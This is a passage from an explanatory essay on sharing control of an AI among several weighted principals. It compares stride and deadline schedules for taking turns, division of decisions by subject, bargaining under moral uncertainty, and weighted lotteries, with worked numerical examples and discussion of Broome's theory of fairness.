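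The stride schedule for A, B and C breaks this limit. After year eight A has had five turns but is due only four, and after year nine C is 0.8 of a turn behind. This happens because of the three-way tie in year eight. If C had won that tie and B the next one, nobody would have been more than 0.6 of a turn ahead or behind at any point in the decade.

Tijdeman found a rule in 1980 that doesn't depend on lucky ties, and Liu and Reis use a version of it. For three principals with equal-sized turns, it has two steps:

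- A principal is eligible for this year's turn if its due, counting this year, exceeds the turns it has had by at least 0.25.
- Among the eligible principals, the turn goes to the one with the earliest deadline, the first year in which it would be at least 0.75 of a turn behind if it got nothing more.

In year eight, A has already had the four turns it is due, so only B and C are eligible. Without another turn, C would be 0.8 of a turn behind in year nine, past the limit of 0.75, and B would pass that limit in year ten, so C goes first. With ties again going to A before B, the full order is A B A C A B A C A B, and the largest gap is 0.7 of a turn. According to Berthé and colleagues, Tijdeman's rule is closely related to a method that Michel Balinski and H. Peyton Young devised for apportionment, which is the sharing out of whole seats in a legislature.

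The limit applies to periods that begin with the first turn. Over a stretch in the middle, a principal may find a larger gap, because it could be ahead when the stretch begins and behind when it ends. Liu and Reis used a computer to check a case with weights of 1, 48 and 51 per cent over 100 turns, and found that every schedule contains a stretch in which some principal is at least 1.32 turns above or below its proportional share.

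### Why the order of turns matters

If each year is worth 10 per cent less than the year before, an early turn is worth more than a late one. The table shows each principal's share of the decade's total discounted value under three schedules that each give A five years, B three and C two.

| Order of turns | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A A A A B B B C C | 63% | 25% | 13% |
| A B A C A B A A B C | 53% | 29% | 17% |
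| B A C A A A B C B A | 50% | 30% | 20% |

With the turns in blocks, A gets half the years but nearly two-thirds of the value, and C gets much less than its fair share. Reversing the blocks, so that C goes first and A last, would give A only 37 per cent of the value. The stride schedule removes most of the distortion but still favours A slightly, because A has the first turn and C has none until year four.

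The third order in the table comes within a quarter of a percentage point of the weights for all three principals. But it works only for this discount rate, and the principals have to agree on the rate beforehand. Shorter turns are a simpler remedy. If control changed hands every month, a principal would seldom wait long for its first turn, and the exact order would matter much less.

Frequent handovers can use up resources whether or not one AI can take on new goals at every turn, because staff and machines may need time to switch from one project to another. Suppose each handover uses up 10 units. The stride schedule has eight handovers in the decade and loses 80 of the AI's 1,000 units, while the block schedule has two and loses 20. Principals who don't discount the future might therefore prefer blocks.

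### When some decisions matter more than others

Discounting makes some years count for more than others. Turns are also unequal when the principals alternate by decision instead of by year. Some decisions matter far more than others, so counting turns is a misleading way to measure control. If one principal chooses the office furniture nine times and another sets the budget once, the first hasn't had nine-tenths of the control.

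Liu and Reis extend the chairman problem to this case. Each decision has a stake, a number for how much it matters, and a principal's due is its weight multiplied by the total stakes so far. They prove that with m principals, some schedule keeps every principal close to its due after every decision. The gap is never more than 1 − 1/(2m − 2) times the largest single stake, so it is always smaller than that stake.

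Liu and Reis use the deadline rule with stakes in place of turns. A principal can take a decision only if it is already due a minimum part of that decision, which stops anyone from getting too far ahead. Liu and Reis prove by contradiction that the deadlines stop anyone from falling too far behind. If a principal did, the amounts that came due to the principals over some run of decisions would add up to more than those decisions were worth, which is impossible.

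In the discounted decade, the largest stake is the first year, at about 15 per cent of the total value, so the standard allows a deviation of three-quarters of that, or 11.5 percentage points. The block schedule fails this standard even at the end of the decade, when A is almost 13 points above its due share. The stride schedule meets it after every year.

The guarantee is weak when one decision has a very large stake. Suppose one decision is worth 70 points and ten others are worth 3 points each, for a total of 100. Three-quarters of the largest stake is 52.5 points, which is more than the 30 points B is due or the 20 points C is due, so a schedule that gave both of them nothing would still satisfy the guarantee. A sensible schedule would give A the large decision, B six of the small ones (18 points) and C the other four (12 points). B and C together can get more only if one of them takes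 the large decision, and then A can have at most 30 of the 50 points it is due.

With three principals, a principal is guaranteed something only if its due exceeds three-quarters of the largest stake. For C, with a weight of 20 per cent, this means all the decisions together must be worth more than 3.75 times the largest one. For a principal with a weight of 1 per cent, they must be worth more than 75 times the largest one.

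Large decisions cause less trouble if they recur. In *Perpetually Fair Assignments Via Balanced Sequences of Permutations*, Adams and Segal-Halevi (2026) consider n people who divide the same n items every day, one each. If one item is a diamond and the rest are stones, anyone who hasn't yet had the diamond has less than a fair share, and somebody has to wait until day n. But everyone gets a diamond eventually, whereas if it appeared only once, all but one of them would be permanently short.

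Adams and Segal-Halevi also ask what people can promise each other if they agree on how to rank the items but not on how much better one is than another. One natural standard is that after two days everyone should have had something from the better half of the list, after three days at least one item from the best third and two from the best two-thirds, and so on. Rotas that meet this standard exist for up to 11 people. None exists for 12 or for any number above 61, so rankings alone are a weak basis for a schedule when the group is large.

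### Whether future stakes must be known

The deadline rule can only be applied if the stakes are known in advance, because a principal's deadline depends on how fast its due will grow. If C will soon be due a large amount, turns have to be scheduled with that in mind now. The stakes are easy to predict for a ten-year plan with a known discount rate, but much harder for an AI whose principals don't know what next month's decisions will be.

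A simpler rule needs no forecasts. Each decision goes to whoever is furthest behind its due, counting the decision now at hand. Liu and Reis report that the gap then never exceeds the largest stake multiplied by

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m,

and that no rule without forecasts can guarantee less. For two principals this equals the limit with full knowledge of the future, so forecasts don't improve the guarantee at all. For three, the limit rises from 0.75 of the largest stake to about 0.83. For ten, it roughly doubles, from 0.94 to 1.93, and it goes on rising slowly as more principals join. A small group therefore gives up very little by deciding as it goes along, provided that its members can agree on the stakes of each decision when it arrives.

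### Irreversible decisions and long projects

A principal's share of turns gives it a matching share of influence only if it can still get what it wants when its turn comes. Suppose C wants to flood a valley, and A and B want to preserve it. Under the stride schedule, C gets its first turn in year four and floods the valley. The valley then stays flooded, even though A and B together have 80 per cent of the weight. If C's weight were only 1 per cent, it would wait about a hundred years for its first turn but could still flood the valley then, because A and B get what they want only if nobody ever uses a turn to flood it.

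The weighted theorem doesn't solve this problem. Flooding the valley determines its condition in every later year, so the stakes of that decision include all those years. If the valley matters enough, this one decision outweighs all the others, and the guarantee offers no real protection.

The principals could agree that nobody may do anything irreversible during a turn without the others' consent. That would protect A and B, but it would give them everything they want for the valley and give C nothing. No schedule can give C a fifth of the control over whether the valley floods, because the valley either stays dry throughout or floods at some point and never recovers. A 20 per cent chance of flooding would respect the weights, but taking turns can't provide that. A and B could also compensate C for giving up the reservoir, as principals trade shares under resource partition.

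Spending has a similar effect. If the AI has a fixed stock of 1,000 units instead of an income of 100 units a year, the first principal to take a turn can spend all of it. Time-sharing then needs a limit on how much each principal may spend during its turn, which amounts to a resource partition.

Some projects also take longer than one turn. Suppose B needs the AI for three years in a row and any interruption ruins the work. The stride schedule gives B three separate years, so B never finishes. When a program overruns, Waldspurger and Weihl's scheduler raises its pass in proportion to the time it used, so a program that runs for three turns instead of one adds three strides. If B starts its project in year two and keeps control through year four, its pass jumps from 10 to 40, and the rest of the decade goes to A and C. The order is A B B B A C A A A C, which still gives each principal the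 right number of years.

The drawback is a larger gap along the way. After year four, B has had 1.8 turns more than its due. A three-year project is in effect one decision with a stake of three years, so every gap the theorem allows becomes three times as large. Whether A and C should accept this depends on whether they lose anything by waiting.

### When principals rate the stakes differently

All of these guarantees assume that everyone accepts the same stake for each decision, but they still hold if the stakes differ only in scale. If B rates every decision as twice as important as A does, halving B's numbers restores agreement, and the guarantee holds for each of them on its own scale. *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Mixed Manna* (2026) gives a related result for people with equal claims to items that arrive one by one. If their values differ only by scaling factors known beforehand,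 a rule can ensure after every arrival that nobody would prefer another person's bundle with one item removed from it. The rule also never leaves a way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

Dividing decisions is harder when the principals disagree about which ones matter most. A might regard energy policy as crucial and education as minor, while B thinks the reverse. Liu and Reis conjectured that even then, some schedule would keep each principal close to its due after every decision. The gap, measured by that principal's own ratings, would never exceed its largest stake in any single decision. An older argument proves this bound for the final totals.

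It doesn't. Bérczi, Liu and colleagues report in *Weighted Equitability and Matroid-Constrained Discrepancy* (2026) that Angus Muffatti found a counterexample with the help of AI. Nobody knows whether some fixed multiple of the largest stake would always be enough. The best proven limit grows with the number of decisions, though extremely slowly.

Bérczi and colleagues also disproved a conjecture about principals who share the same ratings but have no claim on some of the decisions. They describe a family of cases in which exactly two principals have a claim on each decision, and only those two may take it. One case has 31 principals and 60 decisions, the largest worth 103 points. However the principals arrange their turns, at some moment one of them is at least 110 points away from its due. The excess over the largest stake stays below 10 per cent throughout the family, but it shows that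 restricting who may take which decision makes it harder to keep everyone close to the weights.

### Dividing decisions by subject

When principals disagree about what matters most, turns are harder to schedule, but both sides can gain from dividing decisions by subject. If A thinks energy is crucial and B thinks education is, A can permanently control energy and B education. Parties in coalition governments do something similar when they share out ministries.

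Suppose A, B and C each spread 100 points over three subjects according to how much they care about each one.

| | Energy | Health | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| C | 10 | 20 | 70 |

If each principal controls its favourite subject, A gets 70 points, B gets 60 and C gets 70, by their own ratings. Time-sharing every subject according to their weights of 50, 30 and 20 per cent would give them only 50, 30 and 20 points.

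Now suppose all three have A's ratings. Whoever controls energy gets 70 points. If A does, B can get at most 20 points from health, leaving C with 10 from culture, so both fall short of their fair shares. Dividing by subject therefore works best when ratings differ, whereas taking turns works best when everyone rates the stakes alike, because turns are then easiest to schedule. The principals could also combine the two methods by dividing the subjects they rate differently and taking turns on those they all think important.

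Dividing decisions by subject requires subjects that are fairly independent. If A controls energy and B controls land use, B decides where A may build its power stations. The stakes in each subject must also stay roughly the same as when the principals made the division. C's control of culture would be worth little if the AI stopped making significant decisions about it, and no one would control a subject that nobody had foreseen.

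### Two Binary Choices

Moral theories also differ over which decisions matter most. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe Jenny, who has to make two unrelated choices. She must either kill one person or let two others die, and she must give $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to supporting homeless people. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory and a common-sense theory, which score the four combinations as follows.

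| Jenny's choices | Utilitarian score | Common-sense score |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction work | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction work | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support the homeless | −10 | 10 |

The two theories disagree about both choices. For the utilitarian theory, the donation makes a difference of 19 points and the killing a difference of only 1. For the common-sense theory it is the other way round. Each comparison is within a single theory, so Jenny doesn't need a common scale for the two theories.

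Suppose Jenny handles the choices separately. Each has only two options, and the theories favour opposite ones, so neither option is a compromise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a version of the Nash bargaining solution that raises each theory's gain to the power of its credence. If the fallback is the worst available score for each theory, this solution selects each option with a probability equal to the credence in the theory that favours it. Jenny therefore tosses a fair coin for each choice. The four combinations are equally likely, and the expected average score is zero under both theories.

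If Jenny considers both choices together, a good compromise is to let the two people die and fund the extinction work, which scores 9 on both theories. That is 19 points above each theory's fallback of −10, and no other combination or mixture has as high a Nash product. Jenny follows each theory on the choice that matters most by that theory's standards.

Giving each theory one decision would not be enough. If the utilitarian theory got the decision about killing and the common-sense theory got the decision about the donation, Jenny would kill one person and support the homeless, for a score of −9 on both theories. Yet this division would qualify as perfectly fair if the two decisions counted as equal turns.

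Credences have little effect on the compromise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say they chose equal credences only to keep the numbers simple. With the same scores and fallback, the bargain stays the same until Jenny's credence in one of the theories rises above 95 per cent. A theory with a credence of 10 per cent could therefore completely control one of the two decisions, which is far more than its fair share, though the other theory would lose very little. If the fallback is instead a draw for control of both choices, the threshold is about 80 per cent.

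### The small-worlds problem

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this case as an objection to bargaining between moral theories. The right answer for Jenny seems to depend on whether she describes her situation as two small problems or one larger one. She could avoid the difficulty by considering all her life's decisions at once, but nobody can do that. Any smaller grouping looks arbitrary, and different groupings can give different answers. They call this the problem of small worlds.

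The weighted sum avoids it if the theories share a common scale and treat the two issues as independent. With the scores in the table and equal credences, killing the one person gains 1 point on the utilitarian theory and loses 19 on the common-sense theory, so Jenny should let the two die. Funding extinction work gains 19 and loses 1, so she should fund it. She gets the same answer whether she considers the choices together or separately.

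But that advantage disappears if the theories have no common scale and Jenny has to construct one. If she follows Lockhart's proposal and gives every theory the same range of scores, each choice is an exact tie when taken separately. When she compares the four combinations of choices instead, letting the two die and funding extinction work again comes out best. So a weighted sum that rescales each decision separately also has a small-worlds problem.

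In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one version of the weighted sum. In the published version of their paper (2024), they call the comparison an open question.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that decisions can be grouped in a principled way, which they call decisionism. A person's options are the plans they can decide on now. Nobody can decide today on a complete plan for the rest of a long life, which makes that grouping too large. Jenny can easily decide on any of the four combinations, so she should treat her two choices as one problem and accept the compromise.

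This gives the right answer for Jenny, but it leaves some difficulties. Kaczmarek and colleagues don't define exactly what it takes to be able to decide on something, and they say they are only cautiously optimistic. The reply also makes the correct choice depend on the decision-maker's abilities. Someone with more foresight could decide on longer plans, and might reach a different bargain with the same credences and facts. Decisionism also doesn't solve Jenny's problem if she learns about the donation only after tossing the coin about the killing.

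In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) find the same weakness in Bostrom's imaginary parliament of moral theories. If the parliament considers each decision separately, it can make a dominated sequence of decisions, meaning that there is another sequence every theory would have preferred. For example, one time in four, following her two coins would lead Jenny to kill one person and support the homeless, which both theories rate 18 points below the compromise.

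Larger decisions reduce the problem because delegates have more to trade. They can give up a vote on a matter that is minor by their theory's standards in return for support on a major one. But the largest decision, covering a whole life, would be too complex to give any practical guidance. Newberry and Ord suggest that the parliament should meet for decisions that intuitively call for it, with significant moral stakes and fairly clear options. They leave open when the parliament should be able to repeal an earlier decision.

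Jenny could also keep a running account. When the choice about killing arrives first, she can see that it is far more important than a typical decision under the common-sense theory, but only slightly important under the utilitarian theory. She follows the common-sense theory and records a credit for the utilitarian theory, which she can apply when the donation comes up. She needs to know nothing about future decisions except roughly what a typical one is like. Jenny can work out each theory's ratings herself, but human principals would have to report their own, and each would have a reason to describe every decision as vitally important.

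## Granting control by one random draw

A lottery gives principals no reason to exaggerate how much each decision matters, because it uses only their weights. In the three-principal example, someone could draw one ball from an urn containing 50 marked A, 30 marked B and 20 marked C. The principal whose letter comes up controls the AI for the whole decade.

### Random dictatorship and proportional chances

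Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, describes the simplest version, which social choice theorists call random dictatorship. Every voter ranks the options on a ballot, one ballot is drawn at random, and its first choice becomes the decision. Principals can have unequal weights if they submit different numbers of ballots, such as 50 from A, 30 from B and 20 from C. The scheme is strategyproof, but Gibbard lists it among "unattractive" examples.

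Because the draw uses only first choices, it can miss a compromise that everyone would prefer. Suppose A, B and C could run a joint project that they value at 60, 50 and 40 per cent of full control respectively, and each puts no value on control by anyone else. The draw gives them 50, 30 and 20 per cent chances of full control, so all three would prefer the joint project. Random dictatorship never selects it, because it is nobody's first choice. Gibbard uses a case with this structure to show that, with three or more options, the only strategyproof schemes that always avoid such losses make one voter a permanent dictator.

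Newberry and Ord try to avoid the losses by letting delegates bargain before the draw. In their version of the moral parliament, delegates can trade votes across motions, propose new options and agree to back a compromise. Each delegate then casts one vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, a rule Newberry and Ord call proportional chances voting. The chances are the same as if one ballot were drawn at random, but the drawn ballot may name a compromise, so "dictator" is a poor description of the delegate who cast it.

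This system gives even a large majority a reason to negotiate. A bloc with 60 per cent of the delegates can ignore the rest under ordinary voting, but with proportional chances the other 40 per cent have a 40 per cent chance of imposing something the majority hates. Every vote the majority wins over reduces that risk.

Newberry and Ord's example is Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Her parliament has 100 delegates:

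- 40 think that only human welfare matters, and favour the pie because Kira would enjoy it most;
- 30 care about pigs but not clams, and favour the linguine;
- 10 care about all animals, and favour the curry;
- 20 think eating pork is always wrong, and accept either of the other dishes.

Without bargaining, the pie has a 40 per cent chance of being chosen, although the other 60 delegates strongly object to it. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would probably settle on the curry, because nobody strongly objects to it. But Kira would enjoy the curry least, so the 40 human-welfare delegates would give up a 40 per cent chance of their favourite dish for the one they rank last. They would agree only if the others gave them something in return, such as votes on another motion.

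### One draw for everything, or a new draw each time

A single lottery gives one winner control of all future decisions. In Kaczmarek and colleagues' Moral Marketplace Theory, each choice that cannot be divided gets its own lottery instead. Each moral theory's representative gets a ticket whose chance of winning equals the decision-maker's credence in that theory, and the winner makes the choice. Over many decisions of similar importance, each representative will probably decide a share about proportional to that credence.

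A single draw makes decisions more consistent. If one coin settles both of Jenny's choices, she follows the same theory in both, whereas two separate coins could lead her to kill one person and support the homeless. But her expected score with one coin is still zero on both theories, so the compromise remains better.

Irreversible choices are another reason to draw only once. If the principals hold a new draw every year, and C floods the disputed valley as soon as it wins, there is an 89 per cent chance that the valley will be flooded within ten years. A single draw about the valley, binding on everyone afterwards, gives C a 20 per cent chance of flooding it, which matches C's weight.

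Repeated draws and a single draw also allow different deals. With repeated draws, a principal who loses today still has tickets for later decisions and can trade them. The losers of a single draw have nothing left to offer, so they have to make any deals beforehand, and someone must be able to enforce those deals on the winner.

### What a draw requires

Resource partition works only if outcomes can be divided, and time-sharing works only if decisions recur. A lottery requires neither, because it divides only the probability of control. It can settle a one-off decision or a decision about a climate that everybody shares, and nobody has to predict which decisions will come up. In practice, it requires a random device that all the principals trust and some way to make the losers accept the result.

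A lottery rests on the moral assumption that a 30 per cent chance of control honours a claim to 30 per cent of it. If B loses the single lottery, it gets none of the 300 units that partition would have given it. Philosophers have debated whether someone in B's position has received what they were owed, mostly in cases about rescue and scarce medicine.

### Broome on chances and claims

Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* sets out and defends the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness, which supports lotteries. For Broome, a claim is a reason to give someone a good because we owe it to that person. On his view, fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. It is also purely comparative, so if two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to neither is perfectly fair, though it wastes the kidney.

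When two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to one helps that patient but treats their claims unequally. A coin toss partly corrects this by giving both the same chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction". Because only one patient gets the kidney, the lottery is still less fair than giving it to neither, but it is fairer than simply choosing a patient. It is the right choice only if the benefit of using the kidney outweighs the remaining unfairness.

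When claims are unequal, Broome recommends unequal chances. A weaker claim should get some chance rather than simply be overridden by a stronger one. A draw with chances of 50, 30 and 20 per cent fits this view, but only roughly, because Broome says not to take "proportion" too precisely.

Broome's theory also differs from proportional weighting in how it treats groups. As Lazenby explains in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries* (2014), if a rescuer can save either five people or one, and all six have equal claims, Broome thinks it is fairest to toss a coin. Weights proportional to numbers would give the group of five a five in six chance.

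### Is a chance worth anything to the loser?

Henning, in *From Choice to Chance?*, objects that a chance of a good does not even partly satisfy a claim to that good. Suppose you and a stranger both need rescuing, and the rescuer can reach only one of you. The rescuer will either toss a coin or save the person whose name is on a piece of paper. You don't know whose name it is, so you put your chance of survival at 50 per cent either way. If the coin toss gave you something more of value, you should be willing to pay for the rescuer to use it. Henning sees no reason to pay, because counting the chance as a benefit on top of the prospect of survival counts the same thing twice.

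The objection is stronger after the draw. Suppose B loses the lottery for the AI, and the principals then find a fault in the urn and offer B a new draw with only a 10 per cent chance of winning. B should be delighted, and would have no reason to complain about losing its original 30 per cent chance. According to Henning, chances matter only for working out what to expect, and they become zero or one once the result is known. After B loses, its claim is simply unsatisfied.

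Piller replies that Henning has misread Broome. A lottery partly satisfies the requirement of fairness, which is different from partly satisfying anyone's claim. Broome's argument requires only that giving people equal chances is one way of treating them equally, not that chances are valuable in themselves. Piller also rejects the view that a lottery divides an indivisible good "probabilistically", because nothing is left over when two people divide a cake in half, whereas when they divide the chances in half, one of them also gets the whole cake.

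Piller's reply defends Broome's argument, but it also counts against the view that probability is just another way to share control. If Piller is right, the draw treats B fairly in one respect and still leaves it with nothing. That makes a lottery a second-best method, for use when people cannot divide a good. An AI with 100 units of resources a year can divide them, so Broome's theory favours partition in that case.

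Broome's argument has even less force for moral theories, because nobody owes a theory anything. Intuition does not clearly support a lottery either. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe James, who is unsure whether to give his budget to a charity that fights poverty or to one that helps animals. If value rises linearly with spending, splitting the budget in proportion to his credences has the same expected value under both theories as tossing a coin, weighted by those credences, for the whole budget. The two options are therefore equally good under the Nash bargaining solution. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would be just as happy to toss the coin.

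They consider the reply that if a great many donors each tossed a coin, their combined donations would almost certainly be divided in about the right proportions. But they think this reply addresses how donors should coordinate, a question that should wait until we know what a morally uncertain person ought to do.

### Mining Safari: a deal before the draw

The prospect of a draw can lead to a good compromise even if the draw never takes place. In Mining Safari, the case of the giraffes and canaries in the flooding mineshafts, each theory's representative has a 50 per cent chance of winning the draw. Kaczmarek and colleagues score the options as follows.

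| | Equal-status theory | Hierarchical theory |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Toss a coin between the two | 15 | 7.5 |
| Block neither shaft | 16 | 8 |

Both representatives expect more from blocking neither shaft than from the coin toss. Before the draw, they therefore sign a contract to leave both shafts open whoever wins, which is also the Nash bargaining solution. The draw then makes no difference and the decision-maker can skip it. (Counting the surviving animals gives 18 and 9 instead, which makes the deal better still for both sides.)

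The deal becomes more complicated when credences are further apart. With the scores in the table and 70 per cent credence in the hierarchical theory, the draw is worth 13 to the equal-status theory and 8.5 to the hierarchical one, so the hierarchical representative will not accept a guaranteed score of 8. The Nash solution is to hold a real lottery that gives a 37.5 per cent chance of saving the giraffes and otherwise leaves both shafts unblocked. This raises the expected scores to 13.75 and 8.75.

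### Trolley: no deal to make

In Trolley, the case about pushing George in front of a runaway trolley, the two representatives have nothing to offer each other, so they enter the draw without a contract. George then has a 10 per cent chance of being pushed to his death, because the theory in favour of pushing has 10 per cent credence.

This result is exactly proportional, but many people will find it hard to accept. One objection is that a random process shouldn't determine whether an act is permissible. Another is that if the minority theory wins, the decision-maker has to kill a man while 90 per cent sure that doing so is terribly wrong. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about the draw, which one of them finds plausible and another finds "wildly unattractive".

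Broome's critics raise similar cases. In *Fairness, Benefiting by Lottery and the Chancy Satisfaction of Moral Claims*, Vong (2015) imagines a single dose of medicine that could save one patient's life or relieve another's mild headache, and calls a lottery between them absurd. The philosopher Brad Hooker, quoted by Piller, asks why anyone should take even a one in a thousand risk of saving one person's little finger instead of another person's life.

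Piller shares the worry about very unequal claims, but thinks Broome's theory can accommodate it. When one claim is much stronger, a win for the weaker claim would be very unfair to the person with the stronger one, so satisfying the stronger claim outright is fairer than holding a weighted lottery. Piller still thinks a weighted lottery is a good idea when claims are nearly equal. On this reading, Broome's theory does not guarantee a principal with a weight of 10 per cent a 10 per cent chance of control.

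Lazenby goes further, arguing that fair outcomes always take priority over fair chances. This would let a lottery break ties between equal claims, but it seems to leave little room for a weighted lottery that might pass over the strongest claim.

### Bargaining as if there will be a draw

In Bostrom's moral parliament, the delegates believe a random draw will decide the outcome, but the option with the most votes always wins. Their belief gives a majority bloc a reason to compromise, while the decision-maker avoids the drawbacks of acting at random.

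Newberry and Ord adopt the same device, partly because a real lottery could select an option that almost every delegate rejects. Kaczmarek and colleagues' second way of extending their theory to indivisible choices is a version of it. The representatives bargain as though their lottery tickets were real, and the decision-maker then takes the option most likely to win. If several options tie, any of them is permissible.

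With equal credences, this changes nothing in Mining Safari, because the contract already settles what to do. In Trolley, not pushing has a 90 per cent probability, so the decision-maker does not push George.

Most people want that answer, but it is no longer proportional. The theory with 10 per cent credence has no influence over the decision, though its fair share would be at least a 10 per cent chance of pushing. It would have no influence at 49 per cent either, so the 50 per cent threshold that Bostrom wanted to remove returns whenever two theories have no compromise available. Even over ten cases like Trolley, the as-if lottery would never follow the 10 per cent theory, whereas real draws would follow it once on average.

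The weights still matter when the theories' delegates can compromise. Bostrom imagines someone with 90 per cent credence in egoism and 10 per cent in total utilitarianism. This person would mostly live selfishly, but might donate part of their income to research on existential risks. The utilitarian delegates have as little support as the theory that favours pushing George, but they can get something they value highly at a modest cost to the egoists.

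Principals' attitudes to risk can make the same difference. Suppose A, B and C take part in an as-if lottery for the AI. If value rises linearly with resources, they have no deal to make, and A gets all 1,000 units because it has the most tickets. If value grows with the square root of resources, all three would rather divide the AI than gamble on it. The Nash solution then gives A about 47.8 units a year, B 29.5 and C 22.7, which is close to their weights.

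An as-if lottery can also work against the majority. In Mining Safari with 70 per cent credence in the hierarchical theory, the representatives agree on a 37.5 per cent chance of saving the giraffes and a 62.5 per cent chance of blocking neither shaft. The decision-maker takes the more probable option and blocks neither, which scores 8 on the hierarchical theory. A real draw without any deal would have had an expected score of 8.5 on that theory. If the theory's representative had refused to bargain, the most probable option would have been saving the giraffes, which scores 10.

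Kaczmarek and colleagues defend the as-if lottery by arguing that the purpose of a theory of moral uncertainty is to recommend a concrete plan of action, which a theory that ends in a random draw doesn't do. But "roll a ten-sided die and push George only on a ten" is also a concrete plan. A stronger reason to reject that plan is that nobody should kill a man because of a die roll, but someone who accepts this reason has given up strict proportionality in such cases. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open which version of their theory is better.

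Newberry and Ord add that imaginary delegates can stay ignorant of how the parliament really decides, because the decision-maker can stipulate that they never find out. Members of a real parliament would notice over time that the largest bloc always won, and so would people or companies that share an AI. Once A realises that it will win every vote without a compromise, it has no reason to offer B or C anything.

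## How far results can stray from the weights

In the three-principal example, every method gives B an expected 300 units over the decade. Resource partition and a fixed schedule of turns guarantee exactly 300, but under a lottery B's total depends on luck. The standard deviation measures how much that total typically differs from 300.

### Spread in the three-principal example

Under a single lottery, B gets 1,000 units with probability 0.3 and nothing with probability 0.7. The variance is the average squared distance from 300:

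0.3 × (1,000 − 300)² + 0.7 × (0 − 300)² = 210,000.

The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 458 units, or about 1.5 times B's expected total. For a principal with weight w, the standard deviation is 1,000√(w(1 − w)).

If the principals hold a new draw every year with the same chances, each draw has a variance of 100² × 0.3 × 0.7 = 2,100. The variances of independent draws add up, so ten draws have a variance of 21,000 and a standard deviation of about 145 units. With n equal draws over the decade, the standard deviation is 1,000√(w(1 − w)/n), so quadrupling the number of draws halves it.

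| Method | B's expected total | Standard deviation | Chance that B gets nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single lottery | 300 units | 458 units | 70% |
| Ten yearly draws | 300 units | 145 units | 2.8% |
| 120 monthly draws | 300 units | 42 units | practically zero |
| Fixed turns (three years in ten) | 300 units | 0 | 0 |
| Resource partition | 300 units | 0 | 0 |

Ten draws still leave a lot to chance. B wins exactly three years only 27 per cent of the time, and has a 15 per cent chance of winning one year or none. C wins more years than A about 8 per cent of the time, although A's weight is two and a half times C's.

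Principals with small weights face the most risk relative to their due share. A's standard deviation over ten draws is 158 units, about a third of its expected 500. C's standard deviation is 126 units, nearly two-thirds of its expected 200, and C has an 11 per cent chance of getting nothing.

### Lottery scheduling and stride scheduling

Computer scientists have directly compared repeated draws with fixed turns. In *Lottery Scheduling* (1994), Waldspurger and Weihl proposed a draw for every slice of a processor's time, with each program's chance equal to its share of the tickets. A year later they introduced stride scheduling, the fixed rota that A, B and C follow in the previous examples.

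Under lottery scheduling, the expected gap between the number of time slices a program receives and the number it is due grows with the square root of the number of draws. A program with 30 per cent of the tickets is typically about 4.6 slices above or below its share after 100 draws, and about 46 after 10,000. The gap has no upper limit, but as a proportion of all slices it shrinks from 4.6 per cent to less than half a per cent.

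Under stride scheduling, for any two programs, the gap between the slices each receives and the slices it is due never exceeds one, however long they run. Waldspurger (1995), in *Lottery and Stride Scheduling*, proves this by looking at the worst moment for the program with fewer tickets, just after its rival's longest unbroken run. With a 7:3 split of the tickets, that run lasts at most three slices, of which the program with fewer tickets is due 30 per cent, or 0.9 of a slice. The same calculation gives at most one slice for any other split.

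Waldspurger and Weihl simulated a million slices under each method. With tickets split 7:3, the smaller program's longest wait for a turn was 39 slices under the lottery and 4 under stride scheduling. With a 19:1 split, the smaller program waited from 1 to 194 slices under the lottery, but almost always exactly 20 under stride scheduling. When they changed the ticket numbers at random every other slice, each method's errors stayed about the same.

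Luck affects a lottery's results most when jobs are short. *Scheduling*, a textbook chapter, describes thirty trials in which two jobs of equal length held equal numbers of tickets. Short jobs often finished at very different times, and only jobs that needed a great many time slices reliably finished close together.

Stride scheduling is less accurate when many programs have very different shares, and in the short run it can be worse than a lottery. In the earlier case of one large principal and a hundred small ones, the large one gets about 50 turns ahead of its due. A lottery would typically be about 5 turns off at that point, because its error depends on a program's own share and the number of draws, not on how many rivals there are. After 200 turns, the stride error has fallen back to zero, while the lottery's typical error has grown to 7 turns.

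Better rotas avoid this problem. Waldspurger and Weihl's version that schedules groups first guarantees an error of at most 7 turns for 101 programs, and the largest error in their simulation was 4.5. In *A Proportional Share Resource Allocation Algorithm for Real-Time, Time-Shared Systems*, Stoica, Abdel-Wahab and colleagues give a rule that keeps every program within one slice of its due, however many programs there are. They also show that no rule can guarantee a smaller limit for every number of programs. Their rule works much like Tijdeman's rule for choosing chairmen.

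### Leaving less to chance

Principals can also combine draws with fixed turns. If the AI will run for only seven years, A is due 3.5 years, B 2.1 and C 1.4, so no fixed schedule of whole-year turns can match the weights exactly. The principals can give A three years, B two and C one, then hold a draw for the remaining year with chances of 50, 10 and 40 per cent. Each principal's expected total then matches its weight, and its actual total is always less than a year off. B's standard deviation is 0.3 of a year, compared with 1.2 years if the principals held a separate draw for each of the seven years.

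In *Stochastic apportionment*, Grimmett proposed lotteries of this kind for allocating seats in a legislature. When only one seat is left over, the weights determine each party's chance of getting it, but when several are left, many lotteries give each party the right expected number of seats.

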